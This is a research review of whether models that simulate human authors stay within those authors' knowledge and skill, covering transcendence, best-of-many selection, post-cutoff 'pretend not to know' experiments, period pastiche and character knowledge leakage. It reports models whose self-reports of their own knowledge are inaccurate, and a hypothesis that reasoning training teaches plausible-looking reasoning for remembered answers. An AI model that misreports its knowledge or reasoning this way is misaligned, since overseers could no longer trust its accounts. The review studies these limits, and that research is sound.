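Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of law questions and 10% of cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an exam that is half law and half cryptography, each scores 50%. Suppose also that each writes 90% of the texts in their own field and the other writes the remaining 10%. A model that imitates this mixture answers like the specialist 90% of the time and like the non-specialist 10% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, even without lowering the temperature. In one experiment, a model imitating experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as there were many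 experts and they kept closely to their specialities.

Selection among possible authors matters for a safety scheme when the prompt doesn't make clear who the author is. A perfect predictor that was certain it was predicting a lawyer would reproduce the lawyer's poor answers on cryptography. If the user wanted the lawyer but the model answers as a cryptographer, its answers are no longer limited to the lawyer's knowledge or skill.

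Skill generalization produces answers that no single expert could have given. For example, one expert might know who composed an opera and another where that composer was born, but nobody knows both. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and up to 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. They then tested it on two-step questions that needed facts from different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple strategy of guessing based on which names occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts more raised the model's score to 37%. It scored more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, but this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each half of the answer.

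*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports a related effect in chess. A model never explicitly trained to respond to check ranked the legal replies almost as well as a model with that training, because it had learned most of the skill from general practice.

### Random mistakes and false rules in language models

Zhang and colleagues also gave language models of up to 7 billion parameters a reading-comprehension test, and the models answered better at low temperatures. This supports the denoising mechanism, but it does not show that the models outperformed the people whose writing they had learned from, because the study did not compare the models' scores with those people's scores.

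Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much the kind of error in training data matters. Half of the worked mathematical solutions in the training data were wrong. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. At temperature zero, a model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of the test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on the false rules. The comparison is more informative than either figure alone, because models of this size never learned to do multi-step arithmetic.

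Krestnikov also measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model assigned to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the training data would score 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59% after training on random errors, so it slightly outperformed its data even before the temperature was lowered. After training on the false rules, it scored about 49%. The difference persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although the correct solution did gain some probability relative to one false rule of a different design. This suggests that a model will make fewer scattered mistakes than its training data contains, but will mostly reproduce a consistent misconception.

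### Imitating one named person

The proposal to predict humans often involves a single person, such as one well-rested researcher. Conditioning on that person's name excludes other people's errors, but the person's own errors can still cancel out. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can outperform a single expert it imitates (transcendence) if the expert's only errors are random slips.

Psychologists have studied the same effect for decades with much simpler models. They fit an equation to a judge's past decisions, such as a loan officer's predictions of bankruptcy, then use it in place of the judge. The equation weighs the evidence as the judge usually does, but without the day-to-day inconsistency. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed 35 such studies and found that the equations were on average more accurate than the people. The gains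 were mostly small. For 43 loan officers, the equations raised the correlation between predicted and actual bankruptcies by 0.03. In one study of clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the equations' correlation with actual IQ was more than 0.1 lower than the clinicians'.

Even one person can become more accurate by averaging their own guesses. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), students answered general-knowledge questions twice, and the average of a student's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. But practice can remove this benefit. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. After some training with feedback, they gave nearly the same estimate each time, and averaging one person's estimates no longer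 helped, though averaging across people still did. If the same is true of research, a faithful simulation of an experienced researcher makes few random errors that averaging could remove.

Habitual errors remain at low temperature and become more frequent. Suppose Anna plays the best move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%. A model that predicts Anna perfectly will always play her wrong move at temperature zero.

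However, few people have left enough text or games for a model to learn their habits so well. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method needed 5,000 chess games from a player before it predicted that player's moves better than a general model did, and with 1,000 games it did worse than the general model. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games. The paper's own method works with 20 games, raising the share of correctly predicted moves from 51.4% to 53.2%. It can use so few because it starts from a blend of the most similar players who have long records, so most of what such a model contains about a person comes from other people.

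This borrowing can restore the benefit of the vote. Suppose the model predicts Anna's moves by giving weight w to her real habits and 1 − w to those of the players from the first example. Her favourite wrong move then has probability 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.4w, and the best move still has probability 0.4. At temperature zero, the model always plays the best move here if w is below one half, so a poor imitation of Anna outperforms her. If w is above one half, the model always plays her favourite wrong move and does worse than Anna, who finds the best move 40% of the time.

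Borrowing from other players can also make a model play worse than the grandmaster it imitates. If it fills the gaps in the grandmaster's record with the habits of weaker players who share a mistake, it may make that mistake where the grandmaster would not.

### Keeping the best of many outputs

A user can also draw many outputs and keep the best one. In the first chess position, five draws at τ = 1 include the best move with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The probability is the same in the position with the trap, where temperature zero always fails. Taking the most common of many draws would not help there, because it tends to pick the same move as temperature zero.

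Selection works only if the outputs vary, so it gains nothing at temperature zero, where every draw is the same. It also needs a judge who can recognise the best output. When both conditions are met, selection can improve performance much more than denoising can. If the simulated author would find a solution one time in a hundred, there is a 63% chance that it appears at least once in 100 draws and a 99% chance that it does in 500, however common the wrong answers are.

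The extra skill comes from the judge, the person or model that chooses among the outputs. If a person chooses, the result depends on what they can recognise, which may be well beyond what they could have written. If the model chooses, any of the model's knowledge can affect which output is kept, as it can when a user conditions on success.

Selecting the best of many outputs also weakens the authorship bound. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs are predictions of what an AI author would write, and the judge always prefers these. Having the judge pick the best of 100 outputs raises the user's chance of getting one of them from 1% to 63%.

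## Experiments that tell a model to ignore everything after a date

Researchers have tested the knowledge bound most directly by telling a model to ignore everything after a date. Most did so for a practical reason unrelated to safety. They can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, so it is quicker to have a model "forecast" events that have already happened, such as last year's share prices. But the model may have learned those outcomes in training, and telling it to ignore them would be an easy fix if it worked.

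These experiments measure how well a post-trained model can pretend not to know something, and even a perfect predictor might not do that well. They don't measure how a base model would continue a real letter from 1905.

### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o that their memory ended in a chosen year and that they must assume they had learned nothing later. The test included 675 factual questions whose answers changed at a known time, such as whether TikTok is accessible in India, which changed from yes to no in 2020. Another 303 items asked for the meaning of a word that is new or has changed meaning. With a cutoff of about 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The remaining 689 items, labelled "counterfactual" in the paper, asked about something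 that a later event had altered, without mentioning the event.

The models succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the counterfactual items.

In one counterfactual item, the cutoff is 2018 and the question is what year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The Games were planned for 2020, but COVID-19 delayed them until 2021. To answer correctly, the model has to connect the 2021 date to the pandemic, discard it, and work out the original date from the four-year cycle. The question doesn't mention a virus, and people in 2018 already knew that Tokyo would host the Games, so nothing in the question indicates that the 2021 date comes from after the cutoff. The TikTok question is easier because the model only has to recall the date of the ban and compare it with the cutoff.

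### Forecasts with and without real ignorance

Forecasts allow a finer test than yes-or-no answers because a probability can change slightly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest training cutoff, so every model could have learned them. The other 276 outcomes came after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date earlier than all the outcomes.

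They scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the models would score the same on both. The instruction made the forecasts on the earlier questions worse, but it closed only 48% of the gap to real ignorance. The figure was 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that events the news covered heavily are harder for models to ignore.

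They also asked the models to reason step by step before forecasting, and had GPT-4o check the reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff. GPT-4o found none in about 98% of the reasoning, and people who checked 36 samples agreed with it 94% of the time. The forecasts on the earlier questions were still too good.

The gap was largest for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With the instruction alone, these three models scored 0.086 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, compared with 0.064 for the other six. With step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

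### What a reader can catch

Some leaks are easy to see. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. Those parliaments voted after the pretended date, as anyone can check.

A probability can't be checked this way. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare within a year, mentioned 10–20% as a rough starting point, and forecast 4%. Either a sensible person in January 2023 or a model that remembered the war continuing could have written this.

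A small shift in each forecast can add up to a large advantage. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance on the evidence available at the time, and 30 of them happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time has an average Brier score of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Now suppose memory moves each forecast ten points towards the truth, to 40% for the events that happened and 20% for the others. The average falls to

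0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.136

As with the ratings by simulated consumers, the leak is visible only in the average, in this case by comparing it with the average for questions whose outcomes the model could not have known.

The answer "2021" to the Tokyo question doesn't mention COVID-19 either, but a reader who remembers the delay would notice the problem. A user asking for help with an unsolved research question has no similar knowledge to check the answer against.

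Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured how often models labelled facts as known and how often they answered correctly. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, the model chose among a few possible values, each listed twice, once labelled as already known and once as a prediction. The researchers then told the model to assume it was the last day of the month before the fact's date. With this instruction, the share of answers that GPT-5 labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Guessing would give about 27% accuracy.

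In one case, GPT-5 had to predict Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 as if it were 31 December 2020. It chose the option saying it did not know the outcome and predicted $55.51, the exact price.

GPT-5 was not necessarily hiding anything, because its labels were unreliable even when it had not been asked to pretend. When asked simply to recall the values, it chose "I do not know" for most of the facts, but in a separate test it picked the right value for 61% of those. Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch in consumers simulated by GPT-5.6 models. A model's report of its own knowledge is therefore a poor check on what affects its answers.

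Trading decisions show indirect signs of the same effect. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, had models with 7 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to buy, sell or hold shares. As each model wrote its decision, they subtracted the influence of its memory of what the shares did next. This cut average simulated returns for 2010–2020 by 67.1% for the most affected model. Returns for 2025, which came after the models' training, hardly changed for the three larger models.

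### Are the later questions just harder?

Metaculus questions from 2025 might be harder than those from 2023, and then the models would do worse on them without any leakage. Li and colleagues checked this against human forecasters. In the first two weeks after a question opened, people scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of only 0.011. The paper compares this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be the figure without the instruction. The average gap with the instruction is

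(3 × 0.086 + 6 × 0.064) / 9 ≈ 0.071

which is still more than six times the human difference.

The human scores can't show how much of the remaining 52% is leakage, because the human forecasters always had current news, while the models were told to pretend that the date was 1 January 2023 for every question. A model that fully followed this instruction would have to forecast a few months ahead for a question from early 2023 and more than two years ahead for one from 2025. Its scores would therefore be worse on the later questions, so some of the 52% may not be leakage.

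A comparison of two models avoids this problem, because both answered the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024, with the same pretended date. Li and colleagues give GPT-5.1's training cutoff as September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's as January 2025, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 should have known the outcomes. It scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. A ten-point shift towards the truth would produce about that difference. On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it isn't simply the better forecaster.

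However, the result covers only one pair of models in one quarter, and it depends on their cutoff dates. Elsewhere the paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024. Qian and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of financial facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, as did that of GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1. If DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge of world news ended then too, it had no advantage on these questions. But a model may well have learned the result of an election without learning a share's closing price for that month.

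Official cutoff dates are generally unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested recall of market movements and found that recall could end as much as eight months before the stated date.

The financial facts are better evidence about difficulty because the questions have the same form every month. Under the pretended date, GPT-5 chose the right value 83% of the time in the period it had knowledge of and 39% of the time after that. Harder questions are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

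### Restating the date before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction that Gao and colleagues had used, in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* They had the model write one sentence restating its cutoff, then one sentence recalling relevant facts with their years, and then answer. In their main new test, they took 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and asked the model whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The cutoff ranged from nine years before the event to the year it happened.

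With the original instruction, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 72.0% of the time. Restating the cutoff raised this to 81.6%, and adding the recalled facts raised it to 89.5%. But the right answer was "no" at every cutoff tested, so anything that made the model more likely to say no would have raised its score. The experiment also included only events the model could date correctly, so the model could succeed by comparing the year of the event with the year of the cutoff. The results show whether the model obeys the instruction, but they reveal little about whether it can reason as someone who had never heard of the event.

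The counterfactual items offer four options, which makes them harder to pass by saying no. On these, the two added sentences raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Ordinary step-by-step prompting instead cut GPT-4o's rate to 25.1% and Llama's to 32.6%, and made almost no difference to a third model, gpt-oss-120b.

In one example that suggests why, the cutoff is the end of 2004 and the question asks when the YouTube Partner Program launched. Under step-by-step prompting, the model wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and the program followed in 2007, then answered 2007. After restating its cutoff, it chose "Never launched". The test counts that answer as correct, but a real person in 2004 would have asked what YouTube was.

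### How scoring changes the rates

Both studies gave GPT-4o the same instruction and drew on the same questions, but they report very different success rates. GPT-4o succeeded on 85.5% of factual questions in the first study and 64.7% in the second. On counterfactual questions, it succeeded 14.4% of the time in the first study and 50.5% in the second. The gap between factual and counterfactual questions was thus 71 percentage points in the first study and 14 in the second.

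Asai and colleagues dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, while Gao and colleagues dropped a question only if all three of their checking models got it wrong. Gao and colleagues also counted a success only when the instruction changed the model's answer. A model that had never learned of the Olympic delay would fail because it would answer 2020 with or without the instruction. If half of the items were like that, even a model that always followed the instruction would score only 50%. Counterfactual items do seem harder for models, but the 19.2% figure depends heavily on how Gao and colleagues chose and scored them.

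Other scoring rules are too lenient. For word meanings, Gao and colleagues counted any movement towards the old definition as a success. If the instruction only changed the wording at random, about half of the definitions would pass, so a 70% pass rate is modest.

Asai and colleagues scored only the final answer. One model was given a cutoff at the end of 2020 and asked whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021, then said it had no information about events after its cutoff and answered "No". This counted as a success, although the model had stated a fact from after the cutoff.

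Avoiding the remembered answer is also not enough to simulate a person from the past. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models for the share prices of seven large technology companies one year after a pretended date. They used only prices that the model could recall when asked directly, and counted a forecast as leaked if it came very close to the real price. GPT-4o leaked 86.6% of the time when the prompt only set the date, and 7.2% of the time when it also forbade later information. But the average distance between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491, so it mostly stopped giving the real price but did not give the price an analyst of the time would have given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked 43.9% of the time under the same ban.

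The GPT-5 result is also limited because Qian and colleagues only told the model to assume a date and answer as it would have then. Explicitly forbidding it from using later information might have lowered its accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models did much better on counterfactual items. With the same wording, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. The two DeepSeek models are the fairest comparison because they share a base model. In the forecasting study, however, reasoning-trained models leaked more than the others.

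A difference between the two tasks could explain this. On the Tokyo question, a model that reasons can notice that the answer 2021 depends on the pandemic and replace it with 2020. When the model has only a vague sense that a ceasefire is unlikely, it has no particular fact to notice and no correct value to substitute. Reasoning may therefore remove facts that the model recognises as later, but not their effect on its sense of what is likely.

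Li and colleagues propose another explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards both acceptable reasoning and correct answers, so it may teach a model to write acceptable reasoning for an answer it remembers. They did not test this. The difference they found, 0.022, comes from comparing three models with six others that differ in many ways besides reasoning. Some of the models could simply remember more outcomes, which would give them more to leak whether or not they reason.

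Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps is different from training it to reason. Once the model has written "2007", it is likely to answer 2007. But on the 900 historical events, step-by-step prompting raised Llama's success rate from 72.0% to 82.2%, perhaps because writing down the year of the event made it easy to compare with the cutoff. The effect also varies between models. On the share prices, the prompt cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 5.4%, though its forecasts were again far from the analysts'. It cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leakage only to 79.7%.

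These results suggest that reasoning helps when the model can identify what it is supposed to ignore, but none of them shows that reasoning removes silent leakage from forecasts.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 still leak knowledge from after the pretended date. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models for the exact dates of unexpected events, such as disasters, while telling them to pretend it was shortly before each event. They counted every correct date as a leak.

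| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

Some of the answers in the first column may be guesses, since "tomorrow" is an easy guess when a question about a disaster gives today's date. But guessing can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was right so often at 30 days. Ding and colleagues also found that models leaked less when the prompt explicitly restricted their knowledge than when it only set a date, and less when the restriction came before the question than after it.

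Jia tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, without telling them to ignore anything. Jia gave each model a month of US economic data, with or without the date, and had it write predictions about the market. In all six 2026 models, adding the date made predictions for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm years. None of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure showed a clear effect. When Jia put false dates on the data, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. These results are strong evidence that a date alone can change a forecast, but weaker evidence of leakage, because people in October 2008 were also pessimistic.

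No one seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' forecasting experiment on the newest models of late 2026. Doing so would be difficult because when a model's training cutoff is recent, there are few later events to compare with.

Further training can greatly reduce leaks on these tests. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether sample answers used knowledge from after a cutoff and explain why, then trained smaller models to write the same critiques. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average leakage on the event dates fell from 76.8% to 0.75%, compared with 56.0% under step-by-step prompting. But a model can pass this test by never giving the correct date, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether the training also stopped later knowledge from shifting the model's probabilities.

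## Experiments with period authors and characters who lack a fact

A page of real prose from 1913 gives a model much more to condition on than an instruction to pretend that it is 1913, and is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested whether such pages are enough to make a model write like an author of the time.

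### Continuing prose from 1905–1914

The researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style for at least 200 words. They trained a smaller model on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was published. They compared the estimated dates of GPT-4o's continuations with those of real passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

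The divergence was 0.310 when the prompt contained one example of period prose and 0.350 when it contained twenty, so more examples did not help. The estimated dates of GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century. GPT-4o continued one 1913 passage about film projection with remarks on wildlife and "candid human photography".

Fine-tuning worked much better. After further training on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of only 0.002, compared with 0.006 for a small model that the researchers trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

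The automated judge probably relied on coarse features of style, so the researchers also asked people to judge. They chose 250 passages on subjects that readers now understand differently. One described a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody in 1913 had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Another treated beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency, as a fungal disease. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, always testing it on pairs it had not seen.

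Three experts judged 48% of the untuned GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task hard and often had to look things up. They did not rate the real passages, so it is unclear how authentic text would have scored.

A second test solved this problem by showing a new group of experts the real passage alongside all three models' answers and asking which was real. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the experts had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the real passages, they would have chosen each about 43% of the time.

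Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliably simulating the past may require training a model on period prose from the start. Their evidence is mostly indirect. Fine-tuning fell short, but the experts never compared the fine-tuned model with the one trained only on old books, which was too small to write very coherently.

Some of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's failures came from trying to follow the instruction. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the outputs contained a disclaimer that nobody in 1914 could have written, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the unknown fact.

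### Old style and old knowledge

A model's answer can sound too modern for a period and still contain only what people knew then. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of why blood flows. A medical textbook of 1888 gives the "real cause" as "the ventricular stroke", while a modern model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". Doctors in 1888 knew that the heart pumps blood, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

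The opposite mistake, letting a character know too much, matters more for a capability limit and is harder to see. One question in *Chronologic* asks for the view of a US Army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones in coastal forts. The real engineer thought rifled guns were very important but still saw uses for smooth-bore ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote that rifled artillery was "destined to eventually supersede" smooth-bore guns, which is what happened. In their scoring notes, the researchers object that this answer "knows too much about the future", although it states no fact from after 1861.

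A single answer like this proves little. The question was whether rifled guns were "destined to supersede" the others, so some people in 1861 evidently thought they might be. As with the 4% forecast for a ceasefire, hindsight would be detectable only across many answers.

Style and knowledge are partly linked inside a model. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a chosen era by changing its internal state. When the researchers removed the main stylistic part of this change, the model leaked noticeably more knowledge from after that era. This fits the idea that a model uses a text's style to infer who is writing and what that person would know. But a model writing in an old style can still leak later knowledge, and the style may make the leak harder for a reader to notice.

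### Newer models write better pastiche

Prompting can now produce period style, so the earlier finding that it cannot is out of date. *Chronologic* contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A newer automated judge dated GPT-4o's answers an average of 79 years too late, but those of GPT-6-Astra, a 2026 model, only 4 years too late. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but GPT-6-Astra also scored 99.3 out of 100 on a measure that compares the spread of dates with that of real texts.

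Language models still have difficulty writing what a particular kind of person would have written. On these tasks, GPT-4o scored 26.0 and the best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, on a scale where real answers average 90. The remaining faults are often caricature, such as too many thees and thous or improbably pious women. These faults make the text a poor imitation, but they don't involve knowledge from after the period.

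The benchmark also has 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. One asks a radio engineer of 1924 about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s. The correct response is "insufficient information", and the prompt told models to give that response when a question could not have been answered in the period, so these questions mostly test whether a model can date an invention. On a category that combines them with ordinary questions of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-6-Astra scored 96.1 and GPT-4o scored 65.0.

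Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing period chatbots may come from better reflection rather than from "blinding models". When reasoning-trained models had to choose between their own failed answer and the real text, they chose the real text 71% to 84% of the time. A model that relied on this ability to improve its writing would be using modern knowledge of the past to imitate the past. That may be ideal for teaching history, but the imitation would depend on knowledge that a capability limit is supposed to keep out of the output.

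There is also evidence that naming a year does little in some settings. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) describes a literary scholar who asked a model for the first chapters of prize-worthy novels from 2005 and 2015. The differences did not clearly reflect the changes that literary scholars discuss. When the scholar tried the 1920s, the model did not readily reproduce the open racism of the time because of its safety training. This is one person's experience, but it shows another way that a post-trained model can differ from the author it simulates without using any later fact.

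### Characters who answer beyond their time

Fictional characters have clearer limits than real authors, because the books determine what each character has learned by a given chapter. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) relies on these limits in 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter*. A model might have to play Harry in his first year at school and answer "Who is your wife?" The prompt included an instruction not to mention anything from the character's future.

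On a sample of 200 questions about future events, GPT-4o stayed within the character's knowledge only 46% of the time. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its rate only from 46.5% to 48.5%. Giving it relevant passages from the books, including later ones, lowered the rate to 33.5%.

The models had the information they needed to do better. In another version, a separate step first identified where in the story the event occurred. If it came after the character's present, the prompt included that fact and an instruction not to answer. This raised GPT-4o's rate to 94.5%, although its rate on past events that the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. The same method raised the rate of a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, only from 44.5% to 55%.

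Without an explicit instruction, models rarely treat a character's lifetime as a limit on what the character knows. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had models play 100 historical figures and asked them who was US president at times after the figures had died. Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and two other models less than 3%. Models sometimes declined and then answered anyway. For example, Llama, playing Marie Curie, said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then had her ask her husband and report that it was Joe Biden.

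Refusals also increased gradually around the year of death. To find out why, Bai and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from Llama's internal activations whether a figure was dead. The classifiers were almost always right when the prompt asked for information about the figure, but only about 85% accurate when it told the model to be that figure. They did worst for years close to the death. Role-play thus weakened the information the model would have needed to stop answering at the year of death. But the prompt included no instruction to refuse questions about later events, so answering them was a reasonable way to interpret the request.

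Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested whether models recognise the limits of a character's knowledge and, in a separate run, whether they keep to them. They gave six models 40 real and fictional characters to play. In the first run, they might ask Shakespeare whether he knew what a smartphone was, and the right answer was no. In the second, they might ask what he did when his smartphone battery died, and offer four possible answers and the option "I cannot answer that question".

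GPT-5.5 recognised the limit 86.9% of the time but declined the second kind of question only 45.2% of the time. The failures were concentrated in questions about people and characters from outside the role's world, such as the fictional chess player Beth Harmon. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but then broke it in only 4.5% of cases for modern things such as smartphones, compared with 87.8% for these people and characters. GPT-4o's figures were 65% and 78%.

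Only some of these failures are knowledge leakage. According to the paper's counts, about 80% of GPT-5.5's failures on outside people and characters gave the true answer, such as the name of the man who taught Harmon chess, so GPT-5.5 was mostly using what it had learned in training. Only about 10% of GPT-4o's failures gave the true answer, less than the 25% expected from picking one of the four answers at random. GPT-4o was mostly answering wrongly when it should have declined.

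The prompt may also have encouraged answers. It told the model to "select the correct answer" as well as to choose what the character would say, so a model could have treated the question as a quiz. Han and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o whether the character knew the person before asking the factual question in the same conversation. It then declined 80.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% without the first question, though they note that it may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

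### Scenes with a twin

In all of these tests, a model can answer correctly by luck or incorrectly because it lacks the fact. Zhang, whose study supplied the earlier example of the two Spanish-speaking mechanics, found a way to remove guessing from the results. Each of the 480 scenes contains a hidden fact that names an object and a place, and each has a twin that differs only in the object and place named.

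A reply gets one point if it mentions the fact from its own scene (the target) and loses one if it mentions the fact from the twin (the foil):

D = I(target) − I(foil)

Here I is 1 if the reply mentions the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model uses the hidden fact with probability L, and otherwise guesses. Its guesses name fact A with probability a and fact B with probability b, whichever scene it is given. The average of D is then

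scene A: L + (1 − L)(a − b)

scene B: L + (1 − L)(b − a)

Averaging the two cancels the guesses and leaves L. The method therefore estimates how often a model uses the hidden fact, but it can't show which replies used it.

In the first set of scenes, a character is present while someone speaks, and a companion who missed the speech asks the character about it. The prompt includes a game-style record of the scene. Either the speech is in a language that isn't on the character's list of languages, or the record marks it as inaudible to the character.

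Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used the hidden fact in most replies. After subtracting guesses, the average rate was 67 percentage points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 when the character could not hear it. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, the replies almost never mentioned that fact.

Most of the models had read the record correctly. When asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the eleven were right in at least 87% of scenes. In those scenes, they still leaked at 68 points. One reply said the character couldn't understand the speech and then revealed part of it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." For inaudible speech, two models often misread the record, which accounts for some of the 72 points.

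Facts hidden from characters also affected what they did. In another set of scenes, four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other changed the share of characters who searched the first place by 49 to 63 percentage points.

A plain statement that the character did not speak the language lowered leakage by an average of 33 points, but six models still leaked at 39 to 69 points. Letting models reason first made almost no difference for foreign speech. For inaudible speech, it lowered average leakage by 8.5 points, nearly all because of one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

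Zhang suggests that the models have learned from fiction, where a narrator often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things that a character missed. As support, models leaked almost as much when asked to write the character's line in the role of the scene's author. If this is right, the leaks come partly from uncertainty about who is writing. A document that lists everything happening in a scene, including what one character can't hear, is much more likely to come from a writer who knows everything than from that character.

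### Strong models and changes of format

The strongest proprietary models did far better. Leakage was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 in each of four versions of the test, below 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and at most 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 26 points when the record only listed the character's languages and 36 when the record included a direct statement that the character had not understood. With more reasoning, the 26 points fell to 3.

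When the character could hear and understand the speech, these models used it in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply refusing to talk about what they had been shown. This is much better evidence than a test that a model can pass by always saying no. It shows that a strong model can stay within stated limits on a character's knowledge while still using what the character knows.

But some of this success depended on how the prompt was laid out. Zhang took a short prompt about inaudible speech and replaced its general instructions, character description, record layout and question wording with those from the first set of scenes. None of these changes made the speech audible to the character.

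| Model | Leakage with the short prompt (points) | After all four changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 78 |
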